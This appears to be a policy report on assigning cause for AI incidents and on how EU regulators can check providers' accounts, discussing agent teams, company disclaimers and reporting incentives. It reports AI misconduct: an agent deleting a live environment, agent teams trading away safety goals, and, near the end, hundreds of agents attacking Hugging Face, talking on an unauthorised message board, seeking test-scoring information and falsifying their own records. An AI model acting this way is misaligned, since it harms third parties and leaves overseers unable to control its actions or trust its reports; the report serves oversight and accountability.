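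Better records do not help with diffuse causation. Suppose a hospital's backup generator can supply 100 kilowatts. Five agents, each running on a different company's model, control the heating, cooling, laundry, kitchen and lifts. The installer has allowed each agent up to 25 kilowatts, and none has data on what the others use. In a power cut, each agent uses its full allowance. The total reaches 125 kilowatts, the generator shuts down, and a patient on a ventilator is seriously injured.

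Each of the five agents is a but-for cause, because without any one of them the total would have been 100 and the generator would have kept running. If there had been a sixth agent with the same allowance, the total would have been 150, or 125 without any one agent. The generator would have failed either way, so none of the six would be a but-for cause. Under the NESS test, all six would still be causes, because any five are enough to overload the generator and each is necessary within a set of five.

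Counterfactual replay can mislead in the same way. With the original five agents, an investigator might try these changes:

| Change | Total use | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 kW | Shuts down |
| Switch off one agent | 100 kW | Keeps running |
| Replace one model with a cautious one that uses 10 kW | 110 kW | Shuts down |
| Replace two models with cautious ones | 95 kW | Keeps running |
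| Keep all five models, but lower each allowance to 20 kW | 100 kW | Keeps running |

A provider that replaced only its own model with a more cautious one would find that it made no difference. All five providers could truthfully report this to the AI Office, and none of their root cause analyses would identify a cause. Finding the cause requires testing the models in combination, including at least the ten possible pairs. No provider can do that without access to its competitors' models and the hospital's software.

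Reid and colleagues conclude that diffuse causation can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. As the last row suggests, an investigator should also look beyond the agents, because somebody granted permissions totalling 125 kilowatts on a 100-kilowatt generator long before the trace began. The framework advises deciding in advance which people are accountable for the system. That would help here because it does not depend on finding a decisive step afterwards.

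### When a team behaves differently from a single agent

Models can also behave differently in groups. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals, so the results show which one the agents gave up. A second job, building a news recommender, involved a trade-off between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

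The table shows how much worse the teams did on safety than a single agent. The sepsis score is the share of cases caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
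| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts, tested the finished program less often, and more often left the problems they found unfixed. On average, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. After the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

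That calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The experiments with different team structures are better evidence. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable fix was to make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification first. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single-agent range.

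If a team like this built a program that missed a patient's sepsis, Mythos Preview's provider would have a strong argument for blaming the arrangement, since the model did far better on the sepsis task when it worked alone. But the same arrangement barely changed Sonnet 4.6's score, so the model's own traits matter too. An investigator should therefore test the deployed model alone and in the team, then do the same with a comparison model. The scores matter as well as the gap between them, because a model that does badly in both settings also has a small gap.

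The study also weakens the common defence that a model passed its safety tests before release. If those tests covered only single agents, they are poor evidence of how a team of agents will behave. But Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models and never mixed different models in one team, so their figures may not apply to a product that combines several companies' models.

The garden assistant is too simple to count as a team, but it could show a similar effect. If the main model's system prompt stated that a safety filter would check every answer, the model might have relied on the filter and omitted the warning. The provider can test this by deleting that statement and rerunning the request.

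### Criticism of the draft EU guidance

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 assumes that one system fails on one occasion. They give the example of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement. Another is the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading systems helped to wipe out nearly a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. They want the guidance to:

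- state that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction between AI systems
- cover harm that builds up over many occurrences, including harm that is not physical
- give users, researchers and whistleblowers a confidential way to report.

The first criticism is only partly right. The draft's but-for test does not require a single cause, so with five agents at the hospital, the makers of all five would have to report if their systems were high-risk. With a sixth agent, no system passes the test, because the accident would have happened without any one of them. But if one company sells all six agents as a single AI system, that system passes, because the accident would not have happened without it. Whether anybody has to report could then depend on how the hospital bought its software. Adding a sentence about interaction would help, but less than adopting something like the NESS test.

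The Act is an obstacle to the second proposal, because higher petrol prices do not obviously fit any of the four harms in Article 3(49) and guidance cannot add a fifth. The third proposal seems the most useful, since outsiders may notice a pattern that no single company can see in its own logs.

The EU code for general-purpose models is better suited to shared causes. Each provider's duty depends on whether the involvement of *its own* model directly or indirectly led to the harm. The wording does not require the model to be the only cause, or even a but-for cause. If the AI Office read "led to" in the NESS sense, it could expect reports from all six providers at the hospital, provided their models were in the systemic-risk class. A provider could still argue for the but-for test.

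### Whether both providers must report

In the greenhouse case, the second company must report only if its checking model is in the systemic-risk class. Many checkers are small, so it may well fall outside that class. If it is in the class, both companies probably have to report, since the checker's approval was a but-for cause of the accident. The second company could explain in its root cause analysis that almost any checker would have passed such a harmless-looking sentence, but that is a weak reason not to file a first report.

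The two companies would have different deadlines, because each provider's time starts when that provider becomes aware. Suppose the software firm answers the evidence request on 10 November and names the checking model. If the main provider tells the second company that day, the second company's report is due by 25 November, more than three weeks after the main provider's. The main provider should not wait to tell the second company, which may be about to delete its log.

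Each company may be tempted to leave the report to the other. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that reporting costs a company *c*, and that each of *n* companies loses a larger amount *v* if nobody reports. If they all decide independently and follow the same strategy, the equilibrium probability that nobody reports is

(*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

If *c* is a quarter of *v*, the chance that nobody reports is about 6% with two companies and 18% with five, whereas a company on its own would always report. The model assumes that one report is enough for everybody. The code's wording suggests otherwise, since it gives each provider its own duty and makes no exception for incidents that somebody else has reported. The AI Office could remove most of the temptation to leave reporting to others by stating plainly that one provider's report doesn't relieve the rest of their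 duty.

A similar gap can arise when nobody knows which model answered. If a gateway chose at random among three companies' models and kept no record, each company could say that the answer was probably not its own. Under a standard of "more probable than not", none of them would report. Under "reasonable likelihood", a one-in-three chance should be enough, and the AI Office would receive three reports. At least two would be about models that did not write the answer, but that is better than the Office not hearing about the accident.

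Reports on one accident can also contradict each other. The main provider might blame the checking model for missing the error, while the second company blames the main model for making it. The AI Office needs to know that both reports concern the same customer, or it may count two accidents. In its update due on 1 December, the main provider should therefore name the checking model and its company, give the date and request identifier of the exchange, and state whether that company has said it will report.

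## How providers disclaim causation, and how to test the claim

If both providers report the greenhouse accident, the AI Office can compare their accounts. But a provider that decides its model was not a cause files no report, and the Office may never learn of that decision. Companies have already used several arguments to deny that their products caused harm, mostly in statements to the press and to courts, and the main model's provider could adapt each of them.

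| Claim | The garden provider's version | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other software or data did it | The old sheet misled our model. | Even a cautious model nearly always gives the harmful answer with the same input. | A cautious model usually answers safely in spite of the sheet. |
| An operator made a mistake | The software firm should not have banned caveats. | The harm would have followed whatever the model wrote. | The harm also required a bad answer from the model. |
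| The user misused the product | The customer should have read the label. | The customer evaded a safeguard or ignored a clear warning. | The question was an ordinary one. |
| Anything else would have done the same | Rival models also repeat old sheets. | Suitable alternatives nearly always fail too. | At least one suitable alternative usually answers safely. |
| The records are gone | We can no longer tell what our model wrote. | A fixed schedule deleted the log before anyone knew of the accident. | The log disappeared after the software firm's email, or another company has a copy. |

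### Grok and the code upstream

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed code upstream of the language model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of the company's explanation. xAI said an update had added obsolete instructions to the bot's input for 16 hours. It said it then ran ablations, tests that remove one part at a time, and traced the posts to three instructions: to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

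Few providers support a disclaimer with this much evidence, and xAI was probably right that the instructions were a cause. But the model could also have been a cause. None of the three passages contains an instruction to praise Hitler, and xAI wrote that they led Grok to "ignore its core values" in some circumstances. How easily a model drops its values when told to be engaging depends partly on its training. Musk's first explanation, quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which also describes the model. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed to both training on unfiltered web text and changes that encouraged the bot to reproduce it.

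The ablations xAI described varied the instructions. To test the model's contribution, one would keep the three passages and the X threads the same and swap in other models. If those models' replies were civil, Grok's training was a cause too. Outsiders with the full faulty instructions and the threads could test the other models, but only xAI can rerun the exact version of Grok.

A related fault appeared days later in Grok 4, a newer model. When asked for its surname, it could search the web, find reports of the scandal and answer "Hitler". xAI responded by instructing the model not to rely on outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025), though it could have blamed the search results. In effect, the company treated the model's reliance on a bad document as something to fix, and the garden provider could do the same.

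### User error at Amazon

In December 2025 a tool that tracks customers' spending on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, failed in one region. Two months later the Financial Times reported on the outage, citing anonymous sources. One of them, quoted by TechTarget, said that Amazon's Kiro coding agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

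If the source was right, the outage had two but-for causes, since either narrower permissions or a more cautious choice by the agent would have prevented it. Amazon's reply covers the permissions but not the agent's choice. The agent's log would settle most of this, since it should contain the command, the permissions in force and any human approval. Engineers could also give Kiro the same task several hundred times in a copy of the environment and count how often it deletes things. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, makes sense on either account.

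Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, reports that Amazon issued a second statement on 11 March 2026, about outages in its online shop. Amazon wrote that only one of the outages had involved AI tools, and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In the same statement, Amazon described an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

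This closely resembles the greenhouse accident, because in both an old document misled a model and a person acted on the model's advice. Under the Commission's draft guidance, such advice is an indirect cause unless the engineer would have made the same change anyway. Amazon's own account therefore makes "unrelated" hard to defend. Its denial that AI-written code had caused several outages is easier to defend, and Amazon noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

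An internal document for the meeting on these outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Fortune (2026) relays a CNBC report that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The deletion may have an innocent explanation, such as an early guess that turned out to be wrong. Investigators can tell only if the company keeps the earlier version and a note on why it changed.

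### Misuse by the person who was harmed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI in August 2025. In its answer to the court, OpenAI stated that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) gives two of OpenAI's reasons: the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and he had told it that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Futurism quotes another passage, in which OpenAI attributes the harm, to the extent that it had any cause, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

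Defendants often plead every available defence at this stage, so the passage is not the finding of an investigation. It also does not rule out that ChatGPT contributed to the harm, because OpenAI wrote only that misuse "caused or contributed to" the harm "in whole or in part".

Earlier suicidal thoughts do not rule out a contribution either, because a harmful conversation may make the difference for someone who is already vulnerable. The directions to seek help are evidence that one safeguard worked, but they also suggest that the product had repeatedly detected danger while the conversations continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI could have blocked the conversations, as it does with requests for copyrighted material, and chose not to.

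Documents can most directly test the provider's claim that the misuse was unforeseeable. Under paragraph 14 of the Commission's draft guidance, misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee would still count. A company that forbids a use in its terms of service has presumably foreseen it, and its safety tests and usage statistics would show how common it expected the use to be. Causation is harder to test. Investigators can rerun single replies to see what a more cautious model would have written. But the person would have answered those replies differently, so investigators cannot rerun months of conversation or establish by experiment whether he would have lived.

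### "Any tool would have done the same"

Amazon also argued that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but that no person did. Amazon's statement would be true even if other tools made the mistake only once in ten thousand attempts. The comparison helps a company only if the alternative would very probably have failed in the same situation. Similar failure rates do not prove that, as the calculation for the greenhouse case showed.

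OpenAI used a different baseline after a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The alleged gunman had used ChatGPT beforehand. In Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), the company's spokeswoman says ChatGPT gave him factual answers with information available "broadly across public sources on the internet". This baseline compares the model with public websites, much as California's exclusion for publicly available information does.

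An investigator can check this claim for each answer by searching the web as it stood that day and recording how much effort the search took. The lawsuit over the shooting alleges, according to PBS, that he asked when the student union was busiest. Any student could learn that by walking past, so OpenAI's argument looks strong for this answer. The argument is weaker for the conversations as a whole, because no website receives one person's questions over several weeks, which could reveal a pattern. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) counters that the questions were not obviously alarming, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether ChatGPT had any memory of the earlier ones. The full chat history and the account's memory settings would answer the second point, and are also needed to check OpenAI's separate claim that ChatGPT did not encourage the crime.

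OpenAI has since asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These arguments concern legal responsibility and could succeed even if ChatGPT contributed to the harm, so a dismissal would not settle whether there is something to learn from the incident.

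### When the records are gone

Makers of medical devices sometimes report that they have too little information to investigate. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) quotes several such reports from DarioHealth, which sells a glucose meter with a smartphone app. In one, the user refused to troubleshoot with the company, and in another, the user never answered its repeated messages. Nothing suggests that DarioHealth was hiding anything.

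A model provider could say the same of a deleted log, and it might be equally true. An investigator should compare the deletion date with the date anyone at the company first heard of the accident, and check whether the software firm, a gateway or a backup still has the exchange. If the garden provider had lost its own log, it could rebuild the input from the software firm's prompt and the retailer's folder and still run its tests, though it would be less sure that the input was exact.

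If records are missing, even for innocent reasons, the only conclusion they support is that the cause is unknown. In the US system for medical devices, a death must be reported as a death if the device may have contributed to it or if nobody knows the cause, according to *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration* (2021), a study of reports to the agency. Under the EU code, by contrast, a provider that has lost its log could argue that it has no reasonable grounds for suspicion, which rewards bad record-keeping.

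### Why silence can be the cheaper course

The company that decides whether its model was a cause also pays for the report if the answer is yes. Let *R* be the total cost of reporting, *d* the chance that the AI Office finds out about an unreported incident, *b* the chance that it can then prove a breach, and *F* the fine. For a provider that cares only about money, silence is cheaper if

*d* × *b* × *F* < *R*

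For an invented provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is €300 million. Suppose that investigating and reporting an incident costs €2 million, and that the findings raise the chance of losing lawsuits worth €200 million by five percentage points. The report then costs €12 million in all. If the AI Office has a 10% chance of hearing about the incident and a 30% chance of proving a breach, the expected fine is

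0.10 × 0.30 × €300 million = €9 million

so silence is cheaper by €3 million, even though the calculation assumes the maximum fine. With a more ordinary fine of €30 million, the expected cost of silence would be under €1 million.

*b* is low because providers can easily dispute causation. Article 101 of the Act allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and a provider that can plausibly argue its model was not the cause may have done neither. *d* is low because the provider has the weights and often the only complete log. In the RubyGems case, the public learned of the agents' activity from outside researchers.

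Lawsuits are a real part of *R*. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI faced about two dozen cases over suicides and other harm linked to ChatGPT, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states announced new suits against the company on one day in October. The EU's confidential treatment of incident reports should keep *R* down somewhat.

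The sum leaves out that a discovered cover-up can cost far more than the fine, that employees may talk to journalists, and that many people at these companies want regulators to know about dangerous failures. Still, if a company's duty to report begins with suspicion, it can stay silent without deciding to hide anything, by not running the tests that might make it suspicious. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, similarly warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment and nobody sets a minimum standard for that assessment, companies have a reason to do it badly or not at all.

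### What happened with medical devices

American device makers, importers and hospitals have classified their own incident reports for decades. The 2021 study of FDA data searched reports from 1991 to 2020 for words that suggested a death, such as "patient expired". It found 290,141 reports of a serious injury or death, 52% of which reporters had filed as deaths. The patient had also died in 23% of a random sample of 1,000 of the other reports. The researchers estimate that about 31,600 reports, or 17% of those that described a death, were filed under another label.

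The label matters because deaths are the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report. An earlier study, *Miscategorization of Deaths in the US Food and Drug Administration* (Meier, Wang and colleagues, 2019), found similar shares for two heart devices: 17.5% of deaths for the Sapien 3 valve and 24.7% for the MitraClip (97 of 392, according to Cardiovascular News).

These studies show that when the people who file reports also classify the events, a regulator can overlook thousands of deaths described in its own database. They do not prove that companies hid deaths to protect themselves. Some reporters may have been careless, and others may have had good evidence that the device played no part, in which case another label could be correct. The studies also cover only filed reports, so they cannot measure how many incidents went unreported.

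Reports about AI devices contained errors in the other direction. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices. Only two were labelled "death", both from DarioHealth, and the text of both suggested that the device had nothing to do with the death. HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans, filed an injury report after a patient with chest pain received a false all-clear. The company investigated and concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and that the software was not at fault.

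HeartFlow's disclaimer may well have been right about the software, and Babic and colleagues consider the injury label inaccurate. But the company was probably right to file under the American rule. The researchers note that the rule lists user error, along with malfunction, poor design and labelling, among the factors that can make an event reportable. A hospital relies on the whole service, and a mistake by the person who operates it can hurt the patient as much as a mistake by the software. If the EU had such a rule for models, a provider could still write "user error" in its report, but could not use it as a reason to avoid reporting. That seems right, because frequent user errors often indicate a badly designed product.

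### Reporting involvement instead of cause

A more radical remedy is to make companies report incidents whether or not they think their product was at fault. In 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered carmakers to report certain crashes if a driver-assistance system had been in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. A carmaker therefore cannot avoid reporting a crash because the system switched off just before impact.

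Arnold and Llerena's criticism of American AI laws supports this approach. Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, a developer may have to establish contested facts, such as whether a model deceived its developer, before it must report to the state. They think the law should use reports to establish such facts rather than require them in advance. If a full report would interfere with the emergency response, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later.

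An involvement trigger copied directly from the rules for cars would not work for chatbots. Suppose that 50 million people in the EU use products built on one model every day, and that one in 350,000 of them dies on any given day, roughly a tenth of the general death rate because users are younger. Requiring a report for every death on a day of use would produce about 143 reports a day, or 52,000 a year. Almost all would be about people who had used the product for something unrelated to their death, such as getting a recipe or help with an email.

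The trigger therefore has to depend on the subject of the exchange. A provider could owe a short notice when it learns that somebody died or suffered serious harm:

- while following advice from a product built on its model
- through an action that the product took
- after discussing that same harm with the product.

The greenhouse accident would qualify on 19 October, when the software firm's email arrived with the answer, so nobody would have to argue about when the provider began to suspect its model.

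Deciding whether someone was "following advice" is already partly a causal judgement, but it is much easier than deciding whether the model's answer made the difference, and the customer can usually do it. A stronger objection is that providers with good monitoring would hear of more accidents, report more of them and look worse than careless rivals. Publishing the number of reports without explaining this would punish the wrong companies. The AI Office could invite such notices under the present Act, but it would probably need an amendment to require them, because Recital 115 refers to a model that *causes* an incident.

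### Written reasons for not reporting

A less burdensome remedy is to make providers write down why they did not report an incident. Medical device makers in the US must already record how they decided whether an event was reportable, and EU data protection law requires companies to document data breaches even when they do not have to report them. A model provider's record could include the date, the harm, the evidence the provider had and lacked, the causal test and baseline it used, and the name of the person who decided.

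Suppose that the company behind the checking model in the greenhouse case is in the systemic-risk class and decides not to report. It might write:

> On 10 November we learned that our model had approved an answer about a disinfectant before a customer fell ill. On 20 November our head of compliance decided not to report this, because almost any checker would have approved the answer. We have not tested another checker. We received only the answer, without the safety sheet, and did not ask the software firm whether it could have sent the sheet.

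An official would see at once that the company had tested nothing. The company's own lawyer might also notice and order the test before signing. The record would also make a fine easier to justify, since a provider could no longer invent its reasons afterwards. If *b* rose from 30% to 60%, the expected fine in the earlier example would double to €18 million, and reporting would become the cheaper option.

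Lawyers may draft one cautious paragraph and paste it into every file. Companies also have a reason to write as little as possible, because plaintiffs may seek the records. Short mandatory fields would help prevent the pasting, because a question like "Which other model did you test?" is hard to answer with boilerplate. Confidential treatment would weaken the incentive to write little. A company can still avoid the paperwork by never treating an event as a possible incident, so the duty works best with a trigger like the one above. Even without a trigger, the duty would have covered cases like Amazon's second statement, in which the company had examined the event and knew that someone had followed an AI tool's bad advice.

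### Reports from both sides

If deployers had to report the same accidents to an authority, the provider would take a greater risk by staying silent. Suppose the retailer has a 20% chance of reporting, independent of how else the AI Office might hear of the accident. The chance of discovery then rises from 10% to 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28), and the expected fine in the example rises to about €25 million.

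Two sets of reports would also let the AI Office estimate how many accidents nobody reports. If providers report *n*₁ incidents, deployers report *n*₂, and *m* appear in both sets, the total is roughly

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If providers report 40 incidents, deployers report 30, and 12 appear in both sets, the estimated total is 100, including 42 that neither reported. Biologists use the same method to count fish. The method assumes that providers and deployers report independently, but both are more likely to report a death than a short illness. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

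Hennis (2026) points out in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the EU has the beginnings of such a system, but only for high-risk products, and that the deployers' side has not started yet for systems in sensitive fields.

Deployers have their own reasons to keep quiet or blame somebody else. The retailer left the old sheet in its folder, and it might report the accident as a chatbot's mistake. Even so, the AI Office can learn more from two companies that blame each other than from one that blames nobody. The burden on small firms is a more serious objection. A shop that uses an assistant may not know which model it contains, so the form should ask only for the product's name, the date and the harm, and the companies that built the assistant should supply the rest.

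### The cost of too many reports

Even a narrow trigger would bring in many accidents in which the model played no real part. Babic and colleagues found many such accidents in the 943 reports on AI devices. DarioHealth's meter accounted for 275 of the reports, and many of those concerned user errors such as an expired test strip. A remote monitoring system had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. An official who ranked the products by number of reports would have investigated the meter first, although the monitoring system should have had priority.

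Those reports were hard to use mainly because they lacked information, however, not because there were too many. All 943 omitted the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether a health professional had made the report. If the AI Office received 5,000 short notices a year and spent two hours on each, it would need about six full-time officials. That seems affordable for a regulator of companies this large, provided the notices contain enough information to sort them.

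How incident reports are sorted should not depend on the company's opinion of the cause. The FDA's single label combined what happened to the patient with whether the device was to blame, and people filing reports made mistakes in both directions. A form for AI incidents should have one field for the outcome, such as a death, and another for the suspected cause. Officials could then read every report of a death, including those the provider attributes to something else.

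Less serious cases can be reported in batches. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic and aggregated reports to limit the burden, and Babic and colleagues propose quarterly updates on how AI devices are being used and performing. A model provider could also report how many requests its model answered on a subject, a figure that device regulators rarely have. This total is needed to calculate a failure rate, which would be far higher if thirty bad answers about ventilation came from forty questions than if they came from four million.

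Some over-reporting will remain, but for deaths and serious injuries it is better to accept it. It can damage companies whose models did not contribute to the harm, especially if the reports leak, but officials can close a mistaken report in an afternoon. If a provider wrongly clears its own model, the same fault stays in every other product that uses the model.

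## How regulators and courts check a provider's account

The root cause statement on the greenhouse accident contains figures that only the model's provider has seen. The provider chose what to test, ran the model and counted the harmful answers. Since August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to check such an account, and a court may have to check it too if the customer sues. Both would depend heavily on records the provider holds.

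### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documents it must keep, and for any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies. In the greenhouse case, the Office could ask for every answer from the reruns, the rule for counting an answer as harmful, and the results for every model the provider tried as a baseline. If the provider had tested six rivals' models and reported only the worst, it would have to disclose the results for the other five.

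Under Article 92 the Office can also evaluate the model itself if the answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can ask for access to the model, including the source code, through the provider's interface or by other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

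The experts could then repeat the provider's test. Suppose they got the harmful answer in 75 of 100 reruns, while the provider had reported 120 of 200. Chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 1% of the time, so they would look for another reason, such as a different model version or a looser standard for counting an answer as harmful. The check works only if the provider has kept the model version that answered the customer.

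Under Article 101, a provider that ignores a request, gives misleading information or refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to report an incident. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is punishable in itself. The Commission must still show intent or negligence, but not what caused a harm. A provider may therefore risk much more by lying in response to a request than by failing to report an incident.

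Article 91 covers only providers of general-purpose models, so the Office cannot use it to get the retailer's folder or the checker's log from the software firm. The Office could therefore confirm the provider's arithmetic and still not know whether the folder contained the current safety sheet.

### When a national authority investigates the product

A national authority, by contrast, can examine the garden assistant, but a company that the AI Office supervises holds much of the evidence about the main model.

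Under Article 75(3), an authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model may send the AI Office a reasoned request, provided it has first made all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. The Office then has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The July 2026 amendments seem to leave this procedure unchanged.

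The garden assistant is probably not high-risk, so the 30-day route would not be available. Article 88 is broader. It lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers when the authorities' own work under the Act requires it. But it sets no deadline, and the Office can decide that a request is unnecessary or disproportionate. For an ordinary consumer product, the two halves of the evidence may be combined only if the national authority and the Office choose to cooperate.

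### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and the providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not tell Euractiv which companies received the letters.

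Mätzler adds that the Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. The channel for downstream providers may matter more for composite products than the requests do. If the main model's provider kept quiet about the greenhouse accident, the software firm could tell the Office directly, though this would also draw attention to the firm's own ban on caveats.

In early October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about specific cyberattacks by their AI systems, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The requests covered the Hugging Face intrusion and attacks on three organisations by Anthropic's Claude, which had reached the internet during a test. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Bertuzzi's report for Euronews, states that the Commission made the requests because its AI Office had found the documents the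 companies volunteered insufficient.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a Commission spokesperson's account of questions to the two companies. They concern:

- how many incidents there were
- where they affected the EU
- how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

None of these questions is directly about what caused the incidents. The one about changed practices comes closest, because a company can hardly explain a remedy without saying something about what went wrong. If the Office wants to check that explanation, it will have to ask for the underlying records.

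Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was "currently assessing the replies received". People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The dispute over unreleased models includes whether the Act's research exemption blocks that argument.

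Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But the Office may not have enough people to check what it receives. An open letter summarised by Uuk objects that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

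### An outside check at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives some idea of the work involved in checking a provider's account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's agreement rather than under any legal power. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and a copy of a message board on which the agents had communicated without permission. They also spoke at length with nine researchers. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits supplied by OpenAI.

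They reconstructed the agents' conduct in four steps:

1. **Sorting the board.** They reduced 1.2 million entries to more than 70,000 messages and files.
2. **Dating each action.** The transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. The investigators found points where an agent had happened to learn the time, and estimated the rest from those. When they hid known times and estimated them again, the median error was about 12 seconds.
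3. **Linking messages to agents.** They traced messages back to the transcripts of the agents that had written or read them.
4. **Searching for behaviour.** They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model search the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people or to warn them, and then read a selection themselves.

They also tested whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and found the exact action behind 93 and the probable agent behind six more. They concluded that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the activity on the board.

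The investigators had much less material on their first two visits, when they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity. The investigators discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own records only once they had the larger set. Nothing suggests that OpenAI picked the first set to mislead anyone, but an official who asks a provider for "the relevant logs" may get a similar selection. The official would do better to ask for everything that matches a stated search rule and then check a random sample.

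### What the investigators found, and what they could not

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

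The investigators had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour to identify their reasons. In their written reasoning, 97 agents mentioned wanting information about how the test would be scored, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. These categories overlap, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. Stated reasons are also weak evidence of what caused a decision.

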